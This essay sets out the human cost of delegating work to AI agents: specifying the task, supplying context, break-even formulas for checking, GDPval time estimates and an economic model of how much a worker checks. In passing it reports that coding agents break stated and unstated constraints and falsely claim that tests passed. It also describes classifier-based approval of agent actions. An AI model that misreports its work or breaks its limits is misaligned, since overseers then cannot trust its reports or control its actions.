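# The cost of delegating to AI agents: which tasks people keep and how much they check

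## What it costs a person to hand a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on files, programs or accounts. If someone asks for a change to a spreadsheet, a chatbot replies in text and leaves the person to make the change, while an agent can open the file, edit it and save it. Claude Code (from the AI company Anthropic), Codex (from its competitor OpenAI) and Copilot (from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code) are agents for software work. Claude Cowork, also from Anthropic, works on office documents. According to Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat*, a chat needs the person at every turn, whereas someone using an agent can describe the task once and check back.

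Delegating a task saves a person the work of doing it, but they still have to say what they want, supply background and check whether the result is right. Delegation overhead is the human time and effort this added work takes. Much of it comes from the agent's freedom to choose how to do the task. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out that the user gives the agent considerable discretion over the method as well as the authority to carry out the task. They think this is unavoidable, since an instruction such as "fix a piece of code" leaves the method open. The person can narrow that discretion by explaining more beforehand, or check afterwards how the agent used it, but both take time.

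In *Delegating to software agents*, Lewis and Milewski (1997) contrasted tools, which people use to do a task themselves, with systems that people entrust with the task and then monitor and evaluate. They expected the move from tools to such systems to be hard, because people find delegation difficult and often avoid it.

### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's *Set up Claude Cowork to work the way you do* follows an analyst who must update a research note during earnings season. The analyst has a folder with transcripts of three companies' earnings calls, a spreadsheet model and last quarter's note. Before assigning any task, the analyst chooses which folder the agent may use, connects the agent to the office messaging service and, optionally, writes down standing preferences.

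Then the analyst types a two-sentence request asking the agent to check the transcripts against the model, read what colleagues wrote in the research channel, update the note and flag anything that changes the assumptions. The agent asks which assumptions matter most, offering revenue growth, margins, competitive position or "all three", and the analyst picks "all three". As the agent reads and drafts, a panel lists its steps, so the analyst can leave, or stay and redirect it. Eventually a new document appears in the folder.

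Anthropic's walkthrough ends there, but the analyst still has to find out whether the note is right by tracing its figures back to the transcripts and checking whether anything is missing. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong figures because the note shows no sign of them. To rule them out, the analyst would have to read the three transcripts, which is a large part of the original job. Correcting a mistake is a second, smaller handoff in which the analyst explains what is wrong, adds any background the agent lacked, waits and checks again.

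### Specification, context and checking

Specification cost is the effort of stating what one wants precisely enough for the agent to do it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers make a perfectly accurate map only by drawing it as large as the empire. A complete description of a picture would likewise approach the size of the picture, so every usable request leaves things out. The mistake is to leave out details that matter, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. In a picture of a family at breakfast, the wood of the table hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

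A person delegating to an agent also has to specify how far it should go. *AM-Bench* (2026) advises users to say whether they expect a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change. It also advises them to state which data the agent may read, which operations it may perform, which changes need approval and, if cost or delay matters, when it should stop searching.

Context cost is the effort of giving the agent background that the person already has. It overlaps with specification in practice, since "update the research note" is precise only to someone who knows what the last note looked like. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) observe in *Implicit Intelligence* that people ordinarily rely on shared context and on unstated constraints that they expect a listener to infer. A colleague at the next desk already has much of that context.

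Some of the context an agent needs is hard to supply, however much effort a person makes. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026) separates two kinds of unwritten knowledge. Implicit context can, at least in principle, be inferred from other information, such as old project discussions. People have never documented tacit context and often cannot put it into words. Her example is a chemical plant whose owners had moved monitoring into a central control room. Experienced operators had been anticipating trouble from a smell or a change of sound as they walked the floor, and they could no longer do so from the control room. In software, she argues, the missing context is usually the reason for a decision, which people know but haven't written down.

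An agent can recover some of what the person forgot to mention by asking questions. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the best outcome the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without it. A question about the table has high value for the furniture seller and almost none for someone illustrating a recipe. Answering takes time, though perhaps less than fixing the omission later. In *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork*, Lau (2026) recommends having the agent repeat the request and ask its questions before it starts. Lau, who works in marketing at Anthropic, gives a personal estimate of 30 seconds to answer five questions.

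The effort of checking whether an agent's actions or results are right varies enormously between tasks of the same length. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) places mathematical proofs and formally verified code among the easiest to check, because software can check them, and open-ended research among the hardest. A person can sometimes make a task easier to check. Anthropic advises programmers to give the agent a test it can run itself, since otherwise the person has to notice every mistake. Someone still has to make sure that the test measures the right thing.

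Lau suggests that people delegate work when they already know what a good version looks like, so that they can tell in 15 seconds whether the output is right. It seems plausible that 15 seconds is enough to spot a slide deck in the wrong format, but less plausible that it is enough to check the analyst's note, where a wrong margin looks exactly like a correct one.

### Costs that grow and costs that recur

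The parts of the overhead behave differently as tasks get longer and as a person delegates more of them.

| Part of the handoff | Does it grow with the task? | Does it return with the next task? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting folders and accounts, writing standing instructions | Hardly | No, apart from upkeep |
| Opening a session, explaining the setting | Hardly | Yes, unless stored instructions cover it |
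| Stating the goal and its limits | Somewhat | Yes |
| Answering questions, approving actions | Usually, with the number of steps | Yes |
| Reading and testing the result | Yes | Yes |
| Explaining and rechecking corrections | With the number of errors | Yes |

Some of the time spent delegating hardly depends on the size of the task, and this fixed overhead matters most for small tasks. Explaining where a typing error is can take as long as fixing it. The break-even length is how long a task must take a person before delegating it saves time, and it rises with every minute of fixed overhead. Anthropic similarly advises skipping the optional step of having the agent write a plan for approval if one sentence could describe the change.

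For very large tasks, reading the result takes the most effort. GitHub warns against asking its agent to rewrite three million lines of code in another language in one go, because the result would be painful to review. It recommends splitting the job into independent pieces. Each piece is easier to test, but the total amount of code stays about the same, and the person has to describe each piece separately.

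Stored instructions save a person from explaining some of the same context to an agent every session. Claude Code starts each session without the previous conversation, so Anthropic lets users keep a file of facts and rules that the program loads every time, and tells them to put there what they would otherwise re-explain. The agent also saves its own notes when users correct it. Stored instructions only save so much work, because the agent follows longer files less reliably and rules can become outdated or contradict each other. Anthropic suggests keeping the file under 200 lines and reviewing it occasionally.

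### Three choices

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a worker with access to AI, distinguishes no delegation, verified delegation and pure delegation. In plainer terms, a person can bypass the agent and do the task themselves, or give the agent the task. Delegation is checked if the person examines what the agent does or delivers, and unchecked if they accept the work without examining it.

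People may keep a task for reasons other than the overhead of delegating it. GitHub lists work that developers may prefer to keep. Some of it, such as ambiguous tasks and tasks that need deep knowledge of the field, would take a lot of explaining. The list also includes security problems, where the worry is damage, and tasks the developer wants to learn from, which they would keep however good the tool became.

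People who check an agent's work also vary in how much they check, from a glance at the first page to a full recalculation. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends checking selectively and taking the work back when the results are disappointing, because delegation frees time for other things but disengages the person from the output.

The blog post Inverted Passion's *Why AI agents aren’t adopted widely* writes the whole decision as a sum:

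$$\text{net value} = \text{work avoided} - \text{discovery} - \text{briefing} - \text{supervision} - \text{recovery} - \text{perceived risk}$$

Briefing corresponds to specification and context, supervision to checking, and recovery to repairing what went wrong. Discovery is presumably the effort of noticing that one could delegate the task. The formula is informal, but it separates briefing from supervision, and skimping on each has different effects. People who skimp on briefing often get a visibly poor result and learn to explain more, while those who skimp on supervision save time at once and any loss comes later, perhaps to someone else. This raises the questions of which tasks people keep for themselves because of the overhead, and whether people or companies trying to reduce the overhead cut the checking.

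### Approving actions and reviewing results

Checking can happen at two points, and the difference matters because much of the evidence on checking concerns only one of them.

A permission prompt is an agent's request for a person to approve one action before the agent carries it out. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. OpenAI's personal agents show the user the merchant, items, total and card before they pay, and the user authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's Codex separates permission prompts from technical barriers. An approval policy determines when the agent must request approval, and a sandbox limits which files and networks it can reach.

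Auto-approve is a setting under which the agent acts without asking for approval of each action. Some versions remove the question and put nothing in its place, as in the Skip mode that Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes, apart from a few actions that still need consent. Others give the question to software. In Claude Code's auto mode a second AI model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as risky, and Anthropic has made this the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions, so that many users now have to switch manual approval on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the reason: if every file edit and command needs approval, nobody can start a large task and walk away. Anthropic also warns its users about approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with approving many requests in a row. (A vendor's manual is good evidence of what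 a setting does and weaker evidence of how people behave under it.)

People review an agent's results after it has finished its work. In software, they usually do this through a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the stages: someone opens the request, colleagues comment on particular lines, automated tests run, and a person merges the change once the reviews and required checks are complete. Until then, the change does not take effect for everyone else.

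Checking an agent's actions and checking its finished work catch different errors. An agent can run forty harmless commands and still produce a wrong research note, or write a correct note but also delete a folder that it should have left alone. A later review comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to a client, so Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on these than on drafts.

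People who use an auto-approve setting may still check the agent's work. Anthropic recommends one such setting, which approves file edits automatically, to people who would rather read all the changes together afterwards. Someone can also approve every prompt without reading the finished work, so a log of approvals is not proof that anyone read it.

### Delegating to an agent and to a colleague

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that delegating to an AI agent resembles delegating to a subordinate or a supplier. In each case, he writes, the person delegating must specify the result, grant only the necessary authority, monitor progress, verify the output and remain accountable for it. As a warning, he cites Barings Bank, where Nick Leeson controlled both the trading and the record-keeping behind it without clear supervision.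 Leeson concealed losses that brought the bank down in 1995.

The differences mostly make checking harder. An agent can make thousands of changes in the time a person takes to make one, so a small misunderstanding can produce thousands of consistent errors, and the reviewer still reads at the same speed. Organisations have long asked how many subordinates one manager can supervise (the span of control), and Tomašev and colleagues similarly ask how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue. An agent's errors also look different from a person's. Spinellis thinks people have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in one another but have no such practice with fluent reasoning from a false premise.

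A colleague also remembers past work, whereas Spinellis says that agents do not normally retain dependable memories of it. This is less true now that products store notes, but the notes carry over only the rules that a person or program wrote down, not the tacit knowledge that Shaw describes. A conscientious employee might also say that an instruction makes no sense. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents' tendency to agree with the user can make them reluctant to challenge a bad request, and the person who wrote it then has to catch its faults alone.

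A manager remains accountable for a task whether it goes to an employee or an AI agent. But an employee has a reputation to lose and may check the work before the manager sees it. An agent has no such stake, so the person delegating has to arrange that first check some other way. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that for high-consequence tasks, rigorous monitoring can add so much to the cost of an AI delegate that a human one is cheaper.

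## When delegating saves time: the break-even calculation

Suppose a person could do a task alone in $T$ minutes. Delegating it takes $S$ minutes to specify the task and $K$ minutes to supply context. If $n$ tasks share that context, each carries $K/n$ minutes of it. Once the agent has finished, the person spends $V$ minutes checking. With probability $p$ the work is right and the job is over. Otherwise the person discards it and does the task after all, which takes the full $T$ minutes. On average, delegating with a check takes

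$$S + \frac{K}{n} + V + (1-p)\,T$$

minutes. It saves time when this total is below $T$, and subtracting $(1-p)T$ from both sides leaves

$$pT > S + \frac{K}{n} + V.$$

Delegating saves time when the time the person would need to do the task, multiplied by the agent's chance of success, is greater than the delegation overhead. It is therefore more likely to save time when the task is long and the agent is reliable. The calculation excludes the agent's running time because the person can do something else while the agent works. Someone who sits and watches has to add that time to the overhead.

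### A worked example

Take some invented but plausible figures: six minutes to write the request, 20 to supply the context, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. Checking takes four minutes plus a tenth of $T$, since longer tasks usually leave more to read. The condition becomes

$$0.8T > 6 + \frac{20}{n} + 4 + 0.1T, \quad\text{or}\quad 0.7T > 10 + \frac{20}{n}.$$

For a single task, the break-even length is 30/0.7, or about 43 minutes. If the same context serves 20 tasks, the break-even length falls to 11/0.7, or about 16 minutes. Someone who delegates often within one project can therefore save time by delegating tasks that a newcomer would finish faster alone. Further reuse helps little, because every task still needs a request and a check, so the break-even length stays above 14 minutes.

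The break-even length depends heavily on how long checking takes. Ruling out omissions in the analyst's research note means rereading the transcripts, so checking might take half as long as the task instead of a tenth. The break-even length with shared context would then rise from 16 minutes to 37. If checking took 80% as long as the task, delegating would not save time on a task of any length, because checking would use up the 80% of $T$ that the agent's successes save.

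### Cheap repairs and imperfect checks

The formula assumes that the person redoes every failed task from scratch, which is often too pessimistic. For example, if a note has one wrong margin, the person only has to correct that margin. If repairing a failure takes a quarter of $T$, the break-even length falls to about 35 minutes for a single task and 13 minutes with shared context.

It also assumes that checking finds every failure, which is too optimistic. Let the check catch a fraction $d$ of failures, and let each missed one cost someone $L$ minutes later. The expected cost is then

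$$S + \frac{K}{n} + V + (1-p)\,[\,dT + (1-d)L\,].$$

With a perfect check, delegating an hour-long task with shared context takes the person 29 minutes on average, including 17 minutes of overhead and 12 of redoing failed work. A check that catches three failures in four seems to take slightly less time, at 26 minutes, because the person redoes less work, but one task in 20 then goes out wrong. If each mistake takes ten hours to fix, that adds an average of 30 minutes per task and removes nearly all of the saving.

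### What leaving out the check saves

If the same person doesn't check the results, they spend seven minutes on each task (six on the request and one on context), however long the task is. One result in five is wrong, and nobody notices at the time. The table gives the times in minutes when 20 tasks share the context.

| Doing it oneself | Delegating and checking | Delegating without checking | Largest loss per failure at which not checking is cheapest |
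|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 7 | 15 |
| 30 | 20 | 7 | 65 |
| 60 | 29 | 7 | 110 |
| 120 | 47 | 7 | 200 |

Skipping the check on the hour-long task saves 22 minutes. Since a fifth of the results are wrong, this is worthwhile only if a wrong result sets the person back less than 22/0.2 = 110 minutes on average. An error is more likely to exceed that limit in a figure for a client's report than in a draft that the person will rewrite anyway.

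The ten-minute task, by contrast, takes longer to delegate and check than to do, so delegating it saves time only if nobody checks the result. With these figures, the same is true of any task that takes between seven and 16 minutes. An employer who wants staff to save time by handing such tasks to agents is in effect asking them to skip the check.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, defines the break-even defect cost as the minutes saved per task divided by the extra defects per task compared with unaided work. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra defect takes up less than 600 minutes. The calculation counts only extra defects because people also make mistakes on their own, which the simple formula ignores.

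To illustrate the problem with measuring time saved, Lijo compares two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving the errors in. The second analyst appears to save 28 minutes more, but Lijo describes that time as borrowed because whoever finds the errors will have to spend time dealing with them.

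### Review and redoing in GDPval

OpenAI has done a version of this calculation for professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had built from their own work. Other experts compared each model's result with a human professional's, without labels to tell them which was which. To estimate the time a model could save, the researchers assumed that an expert obtains one draft, reviews it and redoes the task if the draft isn't good enough:

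$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1-w)H.$$

$M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the expert's review time, $H$ is the time the expert would take to do the task alone, and $w$ is the share of comparisons the model won. The formula is the break-even calculation with $w$ as the chance of success and $R$ as the checking time. It omits the time spent specifying the task and providing context because the benchmark supplies a finished prompt and the files.

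The professionals who built the 220 tasks in the analysis estimated that each took 404 minutes on average, and others in their field checked these estimates. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review a draft, which the researchers measured with monitoring software. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, or about 4.5 minutes a draft, and its work beat the expert's in 39% of comparisons. If the expert reviews every draft and redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Delegating is then 1.12 times as fast as doing the task without GPT-5.

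If the expert instead keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough, the expected time approaches $(M+R)/w$ and the factor rises to 1.39. With the weaker GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, one try took longer than working unaided (a factor of 0.87), and repeated tries took more than twice as long (0.46) because the expert had to review every new draft. Review alone takes 27% of the time the expert needs to do the task unaided, so a model that wins less than 27% of comparisons cannot save time under either procedure.

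The 44 minutes saved with GPT-5 would disappear if specifying the task and providing context took that long. GDPval's prompts are detailed, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what a task requires takes effort in real life. When they cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

Some of the inputs probably make the models look less useful than they were. The review times come from experts who were ranking at least two results, so someone checking a single draft might be quicker. Winning is also a stricter standard than being usable. When experts looked again at a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only the bad or catastrophic drafts,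 the speedup would be roughly 2.2. But the calculation favors the models by assuming that review finds every fault and, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Lijo replaces the assumption about redoing failed drafts with a range. GPT-5's speedup ranges from 1.12, if fixing a failed draft takes as long as a full redo, to 3.56, if fixing it takes no time.

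Much stronger models than any in the calculation are now available, so the 39% and the 1.12 are out of date. The upper limit is less dated because it hardly depends on the model. If a model were perfect and answered instantly, an expert who still spent 109 minutes on review would be 404/109, or about 3.7, times as fast.

GDPval also found that models won most often on tasks of under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. Longer tasks are therefore not always better candidates for delegation, because the chance of success $p$ varies with task length, and an agent may be unable to do a task that is long enough to justify the overhead.

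### Tasks too small to delegate or too hard to check

Tomašev and colleagues include a minimum task size in their proposal for how people and AI agents should delegate. They count the overhead of negotiating, drawing up an agreement and verifying the result, plus the computation spent deciding what to delegate. They suggest direct execution for tasks below a "complexity floor", which are short, predictable and of little consequence, because the overhead may exceed the task's value. They don't estimate this floor, but in the worked example it is 16 minutes for a regular user and 43 minutes for someone starting afresh.

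Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition" for work that is hard to check. A delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome, such as an automated test, and otherwise splits it until each piece has one. But splitting can take more time. If a person divides the hour-long task into three 20-minute pieces, and each needs its own six-minute request and its own check, the expected time rises from 29 minutes to 51. The method makes sense when checking the whole task would be very slow or unreliable, or when the pieces come with tests that save the person most of the reading. It is harder to apply to subjective work such as designing a compelling logo, where Tomašev and colleagues say a person has to keep defining what counts as good through rounds of feedback.

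Their treatment of context also introduces a privacy risk that isn't measured in minutes. A task that needs more background exposes more private information to whoever carries it out. Storing context for reuse lowers $K/n$, but it also gives the agent access to more of the person's files and history.

### When software should act, ask or leave the user alone

The break-even formula covers the person's decision to delegate, but the software must also either act on a guess or ask first. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for this choice based on expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

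Call that probability $g$. Let $b$ be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, and $c$ the harm of acting when the user doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing when $gb > (1-g)c$, which gives the threshold

$$g^{*} = \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

The software can also ask the user before acting. Asking is usually worth slightly less than acting when the user wants the action, because it interrupts them, but it does much less harm when they don't. For example, acting might be worth 4 points if the user wants it and −8 if not, while asking is worth 3 and −1. The software should then do nothing if $g$, the probability that the user wants the action, is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 87.5%, and act if it is higher. Without the option to ask, it should act when $g$ is above about 67%.

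The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program fails to help. Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when it is uncertain. For example, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week.

When an agent can delete files or send messages, $c$ may be very large, and under the rule it should ask even when it is fairly sure. In practice, agents seldom ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its output in about half. This doesn't prove that Claude Code asked too little, since asking a question wouldn't have prevented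 an ordinary programming error.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that agents' performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as they ask more questions, while the burden on the user grows. The paper's specially trained model matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by favouring questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer.

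### Short requests and full specifications

When a person gives an agent a rough goal and lets it explore, the missing requirements come back as rounds of correction, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. In each round, the person reviews the output, explains what is wrong, reruns the tests and finds the next gap. The article argues that people overlook this time when they see a detailed specification as a waste because agents are fast and cheap.

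In the worked example, spending one minute instead of six on the request for the hour-long task saves five minutes. A correction round might take twelve minutes, with two spent explaining what to fix and ten checking the result again. The short request then saves time overall only if it causes fewer than about two extra rounds in every five tasks. If the person rechecks only what changed, in three minutes, it saves time as long as it causes less than one extra round per task on average. Short requests are therefore most likely to save time when the person can judge the result at a glance.

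Developers supply much of the specification after their first message. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions, describes them as specifying tasks through successive instructions instead of all at the start. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), 87.6% of tasks reconstructed from real sessions included requirements from messages after the first.

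*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested how revealing requirements late affects agents' results, using 75 programming tasks in two forms. In one, the agent received every requirement at the start. In the other, an AI program played a terse, critical developer who opened with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and gradually revealed the requirements. The two best models solved about half of the tasks in the first form and about a quarter in the second, at 2.3 to 3.5 times the computing cost. A weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, lost only 2.5 percentage points. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements were the most common causes of failure, at about a third each.

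This is weaker evidence for writing full specifications than it first appears, because the benchmark's creators had already written the complete specification and nobody in the experiment had to spend time on it. A developer with a new idea may not know the requirements until they see what is missing from a first version. In that case, the early rounds help the developer work out what to build, and a longer opening message could not have replaced them.

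Fuller requests would also prevent only some of the corrections. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. They attributed 15% to underspecified instructions, as when an agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling and the developer wanted separate pages. They attributed 36% to the agent failing to follow a clear instruction, and a longer request gives the agent more instructions that it could fail to follow. These percentages are rough because an AI model assigned the causes, agreed with human experts 72% of the time and could not determine a cause in 27% of episodes.

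An omission becomes a correction round only if someone notices it, and *AM-Bench* suggests that this depends on what the person left out. It ran agents on 48 tasks with complete instructions and again with parts missing, 20,160 runs in all:

- With complete instructions, agents finished 77% of runs, almost always within the rules.
- When the goal was missing, they finished 14%. A user would see at once that something was wrong.
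- When context was missing, they finished 21% and processed about 55% more text, probably in part because they were searching for the right source.
- When constraints were missing, such as a ban on reading certain files, they finished 77.5%, and every finished run broke the unstated rules.

The benchmark's tasks deliberately included tempting forbidden options, so ordinary work should go wrong less often. The type of omission still matters for the break-even calculation, because a missing goal mostly lowers $p$ in a way that is easy to detect, while a missing constraint produces work that looks finished. Only a check of what the agent did along the way would reveal that it broke the constraint. Agents rarely asked about missing constraints, so a person short of time should probably write those down first.

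According to O'Reilly's article, people need to review a specification as well as write it, since an agent may faithfully carry out a mistaken one. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 people who write specifications for coding agents, and on an analysis of online discussions and public code. Practitioners reported that agents were more reliable with specifications, but that they had to do more planning and reviewing. They used specifications mainly for new features.

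That fits the article's conclusion that how much specification minimizes total effort depends on the work. Routine data processing justifies more specification because it is easy to describe and test. For exploratory work, the article recommends fixing the boundaries and leaving the outcome open. It argues this from experience and provides no measurements.

### What better models change

A more reliable agent has a higher $p$, so the person spends less time redoing failed work. In the worked example with shared context, raising reliability from 80% to 100% cuts the time the person can expect to spend on an hour-long task from 29 minutes to 17. The break-even length falls much less, from 16 minutes to 12, because the person still has to write the request and check the result.

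Better models can also lower $S$ by guessing more of what the person left out. In SWE-INTERACT, some models' first plans covered more than 80% of the requirements the simulated developer had not yet revealed. $K$ falls when an agent can find the background in files by itself. Neither improvement helps with preferences that exist only in the person's head, and when a model guesses well, its remaining mistakes may look more reasonable.

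$V$ is different, because a person who doesn't know which results are wrong has to look at the right ones too. Finding the one bad note in 50 means reading 50 notes, just as finding ten bad ones does. In the hour-long example, suppose that a missed failure costs ten hours. Leaving out the ten-minute check is then cheaper only if the failure rate is below 10/(600 − 60), or about 1.9%. Between 80% and 98% reliability, the agent improves enormously and the person should go on checking. (A worker can also check more lightly instead of stopping, which is the choice that *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models.)

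The person also has to know that the failure rate is this low. Under the statistical rule Lijo uses, it takes about 160 checked results of the same kind, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is under 1.9%. The count has to start again for a new model or type of task.

The errors that remain can also be hard to catch. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers' objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them concerned agents breaking instructions or misreporting their own work, while the share concerning faulty code shrank. A false report that the tests have passed is particularly awkward because it means developers can't save time by trusting the agent's summary.

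*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task separately from the cost of verifying it. In that model, people can verify more when they have better tools and more practice, or when they see the consequences of a decision sooner. AI models can lower the verification cost, $V$, by supplying sources and tests with their work. This makes the work easier to check, which is a different improvement from being right more often.

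Checking may even take more time as agents improve, because people give them longer tasks. By the example's formula, a one-hour task needs 10 minutes of checking and an eight-hour task needs 52. The person saves far more time on the longer task, but has to read attentively for most of an hour.

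## How much checking a rational worker chooses

The break-even calculation adds up minutes regardless of who loses them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi, models the worker and the employer with separate payoffs. The worker decides whether to delegate a task and how hard to check the result, and the employer bears the consequences. The worker knows how reliable the AI is and does whatever is best for them, so they skip a check only when it isn't worth it to them.

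### The choice in formulas

The worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $d$, is the probability of giving the task to the AI, and the second, $s$, is the effort put into checking. Someone who does the task alone succeeds with probability $p_w$, and the AI succeeds with probability $p_a$. If the AI fails, the worker notices with probability $\phi(s)$ and redoes the task from scratch. The chance of a correct result is then

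$$p(d,s) = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,\big[\,p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w\,\big].$$

The first term covers a task the worker keeps. The terms in brackets cover a delegated task, which turns out right if the AI gets it right, or if the worker notices the AI's mistake and then gets the task right.

The detection function $\phi(s)$ is zero without effort, and each further bit of effort catches fewer errors than the last. The paper's main example uses

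$$\phi(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+2\alpha s},$$

where $\alpha$ is the worker's checking ability. With an ability of 1, half effort catches half of the AI's errors and full effort catches two thirds. With an ability of 0.1, even full effort catches only one in six.

The worker's cost is

$$\text{cost}(d,s) = (1-d)\,C_w + d\,\big[\,C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\,\big].$$

$C_w$ is the effort of doing the task, $C_a$ is the cost of using the AI and $C_v(s)$ is the cost of checking. The last term is the work of redoing a task after catching an error, which a worker who never checks avoids.

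A correct result is worth $b_W$ to the worker and a wrong one costs them $\ell_W$. The employer has its own stakes, $b_I$ and $\ell_I$:

$$U_W = b_W\,p - \ell_W(1-p) - \text{cost}, \qquad U_I = b_I\,p - \ell_I(1-p) - \xi\,\text{cost}.$$

The factor $\xi$ is the share of the worker's effort that the employer also pays for, for example through wages. Access to AI can make the employer worse off because the employer has more at stake in the result than the worker does and bears less of the effort. If their payoffs were identical, this could not happen, because the worker would have one more option and would choose in the employer's interest.

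### Why delegation is all or nothing

Both the chance of success and the cost are weighted averages of what happens when the worker keeps the task and what happens when they delegate it, with weights $1-d$ and $d$. The worker's payoff is therefore a weighted average too:

$$U_W(d,s) = (1-d)\,M + d\,A(s).$$

$M$ is the worker's payoff from doing the task, and $A(s)$ is the payoff from delegating it and checking with effort $s$. The worker finds the effort that makes $A(s)$ as large as possible, compares the result with $M$, and sets $d$ to 1 or 0 to get the larger payoff. Delegating only some of the time would give a weighted average of the two payoffs, which cannot exceed the larger one.

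A tiny change in a worker's abilities or in the AI can therefore switch the worker completely from one way of working to another. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also added a penalty that grows with the square of $d$, to represent difficulties caused by relying heavily on AI. With this penalty, only workers for whom the two options are nearly equal delegate part of the time.

### A worked example

The paper's default values are $b_W = 8$ and $\ell_W = 6$ for the worker, $b_I = 14$ and $\ell_I = 12$ for the employer, and $\xi = 0.3$. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Using the AI costs nothing, and checking with effort $s$ costs $s$. Suppose doing the task costs the worker 2.5.

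If the worker does the task, their payoff is $8 \times 0.75 - 6 \times 0.25 - 2.5 = 2.0$. If they delegate it and don't check, their payoff is $8 \times 0.65 - 6 \times 0.35 = 3.1$. They lose 1.4 from the extra failures but save 2.5 in effort. Delegating without checking lowers the employer's value from 6.75 to 4.9.

Whether the worker checks depends on what catching an error is worth to them. Redoing a failed task gives a 75% chance of success, worth $14 \times 0.75 = 10.5$, and costs 2.5, so the net gain is 8. The AI fails 35% of the time, so perfect detection is worth $0.35 \times 8 = 2.8$ per task. The first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of $2\alpha$, so it returns $5.6\alpha$ per unit of cost. Checking is worthwhile only if $5.6\alpha > 1$, which requires the worker's checking ability $\alpha$ to be above about 0.18.

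Above that level, the worker adds effort until adding more is no longer worthwhile, which happens when $(1+2\alpha s)^2 = 5.6\alpha$. The table gives the outcomes.

| | Effort | AI errors caught | Correct results | Worker's payoff | Employer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | – | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegating, ability 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegating, ability 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 69% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
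| Delegating, ability 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Delegating, ability 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Every worker in the table prefers to delegate, but the employer gains only if the worker's checking ability is above about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the worker checks, but the employer would still be better off without the AI. Requiring someone to look at every result would not help with these workers, because they already do.

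Even the best checker checks less than the employer would like. At an ability of 1, the worker chooses an effort of 0.68, although full effort would raise the employer's value from 8.5 to about 9.0. This choice is rational because the worker bears the whole burden of extra checking, while the employer gets most of the benefit.

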